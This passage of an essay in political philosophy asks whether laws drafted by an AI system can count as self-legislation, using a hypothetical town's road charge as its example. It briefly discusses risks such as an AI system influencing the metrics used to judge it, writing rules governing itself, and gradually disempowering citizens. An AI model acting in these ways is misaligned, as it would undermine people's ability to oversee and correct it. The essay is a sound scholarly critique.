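The paper considers whether a person's intention can count as the intention behind a law that a chatbot writes. If a human drafter uses AI only for research, the law is still hers. In a case like Porto Alegre, the person who writes the prompt intends to make a law of a certain kind, but nobody intends the particular words. If an AI system made laws without any human prompt, there would be no human intention to count.

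Rabanos and Spaić prefer to drop the requirement. They draw on the Swedish philosopher Karl Olivecrona, who thought that a legal rule works because it has gone through the right formalities and is labelled "law", whatever its makers had in mind. They also cite Francesca Poggi, who argues that members of a legislature share only an intention to take part in a procedure and accept its result. Judges and citizens then settle what the words mean.

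Rabanos and Spaić imagine a tribe with no formal rules whose members find a book of commands, hold a meeting and decide to live by it. One of them later discovers that the text came from cats jumping on typewriters, and that a man had collected the parts that made sense. The tribe member runs home shouting that the tribe has no law. According to Rabanos and Spaić, he is mistaken, because the tribe has been using the book as law.

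This is convincing, but a philosopher who thinks law requires intention could agree about the tribe, because its members meant the book to count as law when they adopted it, just as the councillors of Porto Alegre meant to enact the ordinance. A drafter's lack of intentions therefore seems to matter only where nobody votes. Under blocking power, the road charge becomes law because a deadline passes, and the only relevant intention may belong to the people who set the deadline years earlier.

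The argument also does not show that the residents wrote the charge, since even laws that a conqueror imposes can be valid. The tribe has a better claim to self-legislation because it met and chose the book, but a member who comes to regret one of the book's rules would want to know whether the tribe can cross it out.

### What a drafter has to decide

Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026) presents an article in which the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni divides lawmaking into two functions. He argues that AI can help legislatures gather, compare and communicate knowledge, but that democratically authorised institutions should keep legislative judgment, which includes balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. One of his reasons is that legislation shapes the future while AI's knowledge depends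 on the past. This is a weak reason, since human drafters also learn from the past, and responsibility is a better one.

Counting cars in the town and predicting how many drivers a £5 charge would deter is gathering knowledge, but deciding who should pay how much is a judgment. An AI system could stay within Zamboni's limits by preparing several tables of charges for an elected council to choose from. The town has no council, so its drafter makes the judgment.

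Two sets of experiments count against one possible defence, that a machine has no interests and so can draft what the residents would want without adding views of its own. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked six families of language models to write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, one model played six or seven characters who debated and voted. The 40 constitutions shared a core that included due process and protection from arbitrary termination, but each family also had its own recurring emphasis. One family devoted half its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while another gave that theme 12 per cent. The models tended not to include provisions about humans unless the task called for them.

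Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a test of four models on dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley by pulling a lever. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge or sacrificing a patient, three of the models were willing and Claude was very hesitant. Both experiments suggest that a town choosing an AI drafter is also choosing a moral outlook, perhaps without knowing which, although neither experiment was about traffic. The residents have no power to instruct their model, and Engel remarks that this choice would be less concerning if legislators could instruct a model to reason as they think right.

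Engel also reports a laboratory experiment that partly supports the defender. Participants earned money and paid 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to an organisation from a list of ten. They could pay a little extra to influence the choice instead of leaving it to chance, and they paid more when they could get more influence. But most believed, correctly, that others would also choose recipients they found acceptable, and Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to send the money where they preferred. If residents feel the same about laws, they may not miss the power to propose as long as the drafter serves them well, though being content with their laws wouldn't show that they had made them. They would still have reason to want the power as insurance, because they can't know in advance that the drafter will always serve them well.

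### Votes for AI systems

In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks under what conditions an AI system should have a vote in political decisions. Lebrun looks at why people have votes and considers whether an AI system could satisfy those reasons better in some contexts. It might take in more information, avoid some human biases or represent people who can't vote, such as future generations. Lebrun then weighs objections, including threats to self-rule, the danger that someone will manipulate the system, and the demand that citizens be able to remove decision-makers and ask them for reasons.

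Whether an AI system should have a vote depends on why people vote. A well-informed system has a good case if people vote because each knows something useful, but a poor one if they vote because they have to live under the result, since the system will never pay the road charge. A system that knows how today's charge will affect people born in 2060 can also tell the residents without having a vote. In the town, giving a vote to the system that drafts the laws would weaken the residents' veto, which is their only power over it.

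Residents might instead let AI systems cast their votes. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI delegate that learns her views and votes for her on every bill. She could decide how much freedom to give it and step in at any time. Lavi hopes this would make direct democracy possible in large societies, where nobody has time to read every law.

Lavi's scheme would help a resident who faced forty ballots a year. But Rousseau thought that a people could transfer its power but not its will, and a delegate that votes as it predicts she would want is deciding for her even when it predicts correctly. The scheme is most defensible when a citizen reads her delegate's votes and often overrules them. In the worst case, an AI system writes a town's bill, ten thousand AI delegates approve it and no human reads it. Kolt points out that AI systems in different legal roles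 may be built on the same few underlying models and share their values. The delegates might then approve the bill partly because they have the same leanings as the system that drafted it.

### Laws that citizens cannot follow

Residents can argue with a drafter that has leanings if they can understand its reasons. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, asks what happens if they can't. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and citizens have comparable minds, so citizens can follow a justification, judge a ruler's record and contest a decision.

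To test this assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. It has authority over a limited field, and humans can legally override it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost finds that it still fails four of six requirements of good government for structural reasons. Better institutions might address its tendency to acquire new tasks and the danger of relying on a single system. But Rost thinks its failures on legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory.

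Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. Opaque reasoning is hidden, but people could follow it if they had access. Rost's example is a tool for predicting reoffending, which a Wisconsin court allowed judges to consult in 2016 although its developer kept the method secret. People couldn't follow incomprehensible reasoning even if they could inspect all of it, because it involves steps that human minds can't take. Research may solve opacity, but Rost sees no such solution for incomprehensibility.

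But the residents may not need to follow all of the drafter's reasoning. A planner can't reconstruct every thought that led her to an idea, and nobody rejects her bill for that. The residents do need to be able to judge the reasons for the charge. Anyone can check that the first bus leaves after a cleaner's shift begins, no matter how the drafter noticed it.

Forecasts are harder to check. If the system predicts that a lorry ban would cut off the hospital's supplies within three years, and nobody can follow the calculation, the residents can still consider how often its earlier predictions came true. Rost replies that a sufficiently capable system could influence the measures by which people judge it. That worry is remote for traffic counts but more serious for a pension law, because its results take decades to appear.

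Rost also argues that a formal right to override a system is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. The residents' veto has this weakness, because to use it well they have to know what will happen if they refuse a bill. Oregon's school officials gained from voters' mistaken beliefs about this. If only the drafter understood the consequences of refusal, it would have the same advantage on every difficult bill. Still, the town's system can't enact or enforce anything. It needs the residents' votes, so it is easier to resist than a ruler that could act without them.

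In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a related fear that doesn't depend on one superior system. They describe states that hand over the drafting, interpretation and enforcement of law to AI systems bit by bit, because each step makes the state more efficient. Politicians would still make decisions and people would still vote, but the law could become "alien" to those who live under it. In the extreme case, it would suit machines so well that people couldn't deal with it without an AI system's help.

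Suppose the £5 road charge becomes a formula with three hundred variables that changes every minute with the traffic. The cleaner sees on an app that this morning's trip cost £7.15. She can vote against the formula, but she can't identify what is unfair about it, so she can't give her neighbours a reason to join her. Kolt argues that rules adapting in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power.

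Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable. The town could refuse to consider any bill that an ordinary resident can't read in ten minutes. A simpler charge might control traffic less well, and Rost warns that a system loses its advantage if it may reason only in ways that humans can follow. The residents might reasonably accept those drawbacks, but with only a veto they couldn't adopt the ten-minute rule unless the drafter proposed it.

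### Four arrangements for the town

Suppose now that the town's AI system makes no legal mistakes, writes clearly and is the only drafter. The residents could have any of four sets of powers over it:

1. They can block a bill by collecting enough objections before a deadline.
2. They vote on every bill, and it becomes law only if a majority says yes.
3. They vote on every bill, and can also return one with instructions, which the system must carry out before they vote again.
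4. They vote on every bill, and a few hundred of them can also order a vote on any subject, including the repeal of an old law. The system writes the text, but the residents who asked for it decide when it is ready.

Under the last arrangement, the AI system still does all the drafting but no longer controls what comes to a vote. Residents relate to it roughly as a client relates to the solicitor who writes her will.

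The table shows how these arrangements fare on four tests. A £5 charge on every driver passes Kant's test whoever drafts it, so the Kant column covers the arrangement itself and who judges the laws it produces.

| Residents' powers | Rousseau: does a positive act of the people make the law? | Kant: could a people impose the arrangement on itself, and who judges the laws? | Habermas: could public reasons start and shape the law? | Pettit: does popular influence give the law direction? |
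|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | No, unless objections lead to a vote | Only provisionally; the AI system judges | Neither, as of right | Hardly any |
| Ratification | Yes at first, but they can't renew or revoke it | Only provisionally; residents judge new laws, the system decides whether to reopen old ones | Neither, as of right | Some, if the system needs a new law |
| Ratification and return | Yes at first, but they can't renew or revoke it | Only provisionally; residents judge new laws, the system decides whether to reopen old ones | They can shape it but not start it | Yes, on bills the system sends |
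| Ratification, initiative and repeal | Yes, and later silence can confirm it | Yes; residents judge new and old laws | Both, if residents can afford to use the procedure | Yes for majorities, less for individuals |

Several of these answers are open to dispute.

### Rousseau's lawgiver as a precedent

Rousseau's lawgiver is the best precedent in this tradition for an AI drafter. He could write a people's laws, but only the people could enact them. Ratification by the people meets that condition whether Lycurgus, a consultant or an AI system wrote the bill.

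The AI system differs from Rousseau's lawgiver, who leaves once his work is done and whose office is not part of the constitution he designs. The town's constitution names the AI system as the only source of bills, which makes it more like Geneva's Small Council than a visiting founder. The models' leanings also make it doubtful that an AI system has the detachment Rousseau wanted.

Rousseau also insisted that whoever commands the laws must not command people. Kolt expects AI agents to enforce laws as well as write them. If the system that drafts the road charge also runs the cameras, decides which drivers to pursue and issues the fines, the town can no longer cite Rousseau's lawgiver to defend the arrangement.

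Some residents may vote yes simply because the system is cleverer than they are, much as a people might accept laws because the lawgiver says they come from the gods. Trusting the system is more reasonable, since residents can look at its record. But if they never consider whether a particular bill is good, their vote adds little judgment of their own, and the "yes" in the table records little more than a legal act.

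If citizens have only the power to block laws, a law may pass without their doing anything. Rousseau let silence confirm leaders' orders but not new laws, and silence is even harder to interpret when an AI system drafts laws quickly. Kolt warns that AI systems might produce rules faster than people can learn what the law is. If a system published forty bills in a week and nobody objected to the thirty-eighth, the reason would probably be that nobody had read that far. A town could adopt the French scheme of 1793, in which enough objections lead to a general vote, but only the bills that passed such a vote would have the people's positive consent.

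### Who applies Kant's test

Kant might have allowed an AI system to be the town's only proposer for a limited time, as he allowed a fixed religious order. But the power to block or ratify laws does not end that period. A monarch dies, and his heir may be a reformer, whereas an AI system could keep its post indefinitely. Its makers could also replace it, without asking the residents, with a version that has different leanings.

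An AI system might judge what people could agree to better than Kant's well-meaning ruler. It could ask every resident when she starts work and how she gets there, so it would be less likely to overlook the cleaner. Its guesses about possible consent would then rest on residents' answers rather than imagination alone, which is the strongest case for giving it a large role under blocking power.

Kant argued that anyone who makes arrangements for other people may wrong them, and his argument doesn't depend on the decider being careless or human. If residents can only block laws, the AI system's judgment stands unless enough of them organise against it. They would also need to be able to follow its reasons, because Kant's publicity test shows very little if nobody understands the published principle.

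Under ratification, the residents judge new laws. They may judge badly, and a majority could still approve the double charge before six. The initiative lets the cleaner's allies ask for repeal, but the same majority can refuse them, and none of the four arrangements includes a court.

### Starting a law and shaping it

Rost thinks that an AI ruler fails Habermas's test because it takes no part in human communication. This argument is weaker against a system that only drafts laws, since it can explain a bill to a citizen, consider her objection and change the text. Many civil servants never speak in public, and Habermas does not object to laws that they draft. His test is whether citizens' reasons influence the law, so whether the drafter has to respond to those reasons matters more than what kind of thing it is.

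If citizens can only block or ratify bills, an AI system that drafts them doesn't have to respond to citizens' objections, though a sensible system might. Giving citizens the power to return a bill creates that duty. Residents who refuse an £8 charge, for example, could then tell the drafter what was wrong with it.

The residents would first have to agree on what to ask for. An AI system could read a comment from every voter, and typed comments would avoid the handwriting problem that helped to defeat Dürrenmatt's plan to let Swiss voters give reasons on their ballot papers. But whoever summarises ten thousand comments decides what the town meant, and the drafter is a poor choice for that job. It would be safer for the residents to vote on the wording of the instructions. With three or more options, though, their majority preferences could form a cycle, like those of Anna, Ben and Clara.

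Residents who return a bill with instructions can use that power to start a law only if the instructions may cover subjects outside the bill. They could then return a bill about parking with an order to provide a bus at five, and the power would begin to work like an initiative. But they would still need a bill to return. The town could solve this by holding a yearly vote on its existing traffic rules, which would stay in force until residents approved a replacement. The drafter could then no longer protect an old charge by sending no bill. Rousseau's assemblies on fixed dates served a similar purpose.

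The initiative passes Habermas's test more clearly, but only if residents' reasons are their own. If the drafter also writes the speeches, the letters to the local paper and the answers to residents' questions about the bill, public opinion may just repeat the drafter's reasons. The undisclosed speeches in Britain and Sweden are a small example of why disclosure matters. A resident can still make an argument that a chatbot suggested her own, as long as she has thought about it and could defend it to someone who disagreed.

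### What would give the drafter direction

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the drafter wants a £9 charge. An AI system may have no preferred charge, and someone could instruct it to propose the one the median resident prefers, £5. The residents would then appear to lose nothing by having only a vote.

Someone still has to give that instruction and check that the system follows it. The residents have no power to do either, so they would get the £5 charge only because whoever set up the system chose to serve them. For Pettit, a benefit that depends on another's goodwill is not control. If the instruction changed, the AI system might bargain better than any consultant. Engel describes how election campaigns could build digital twins of the population to predict how people will vote. A drafter with such a tool could work out that £8 would pass and £8.50 would fail, and the residents would lose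 the protection they get when a drafter doesn't know how high a charge they would accept.

Voting no may also put little pressure on an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that this dependence may have mattered even more than elections. Geneva's Small Council compromised when it needed new syndics. An AI system has no salary to lose and no office to seek, so it would lose nothing if the town rejected its bills for ten years. The company that runs it might be easier to influence, especially if it took a share of the charge, but the residents would then be bargaining with a company with a reason to want a higher charge.

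The power to return bills lets residents direct the law on any subject the system raises. The initiative goes further because residents can use it to order a £5 charge that the system would never have offered. To give them lasting control, the initiative must also cover the system's own role as drafter. Kolt warns that an AI system with influence over the law could write the rules that apply to itself. His existing, small-scale example is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document meant to guide the model's behaviour, which credits several Claude models with contributing to it, often by supplying first drafts.

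In the town, a bill to open the system's records, limit its role or replace it with human drafters would concern the system's own job. Residents who had only a veto, or a veto and the power to return bills, would have to wait for the system to propose such a bill. The initiative would let them order one themselves, though it would be wise to have someone other than the system write it.

The initiative still favours people who can collect signatures. A cleaner who starts work at five may not find a few hundred supporters, however good her complaint about the charge is. Pettit would want her to be able to take the complaint to an ombudsman or a court on her own.
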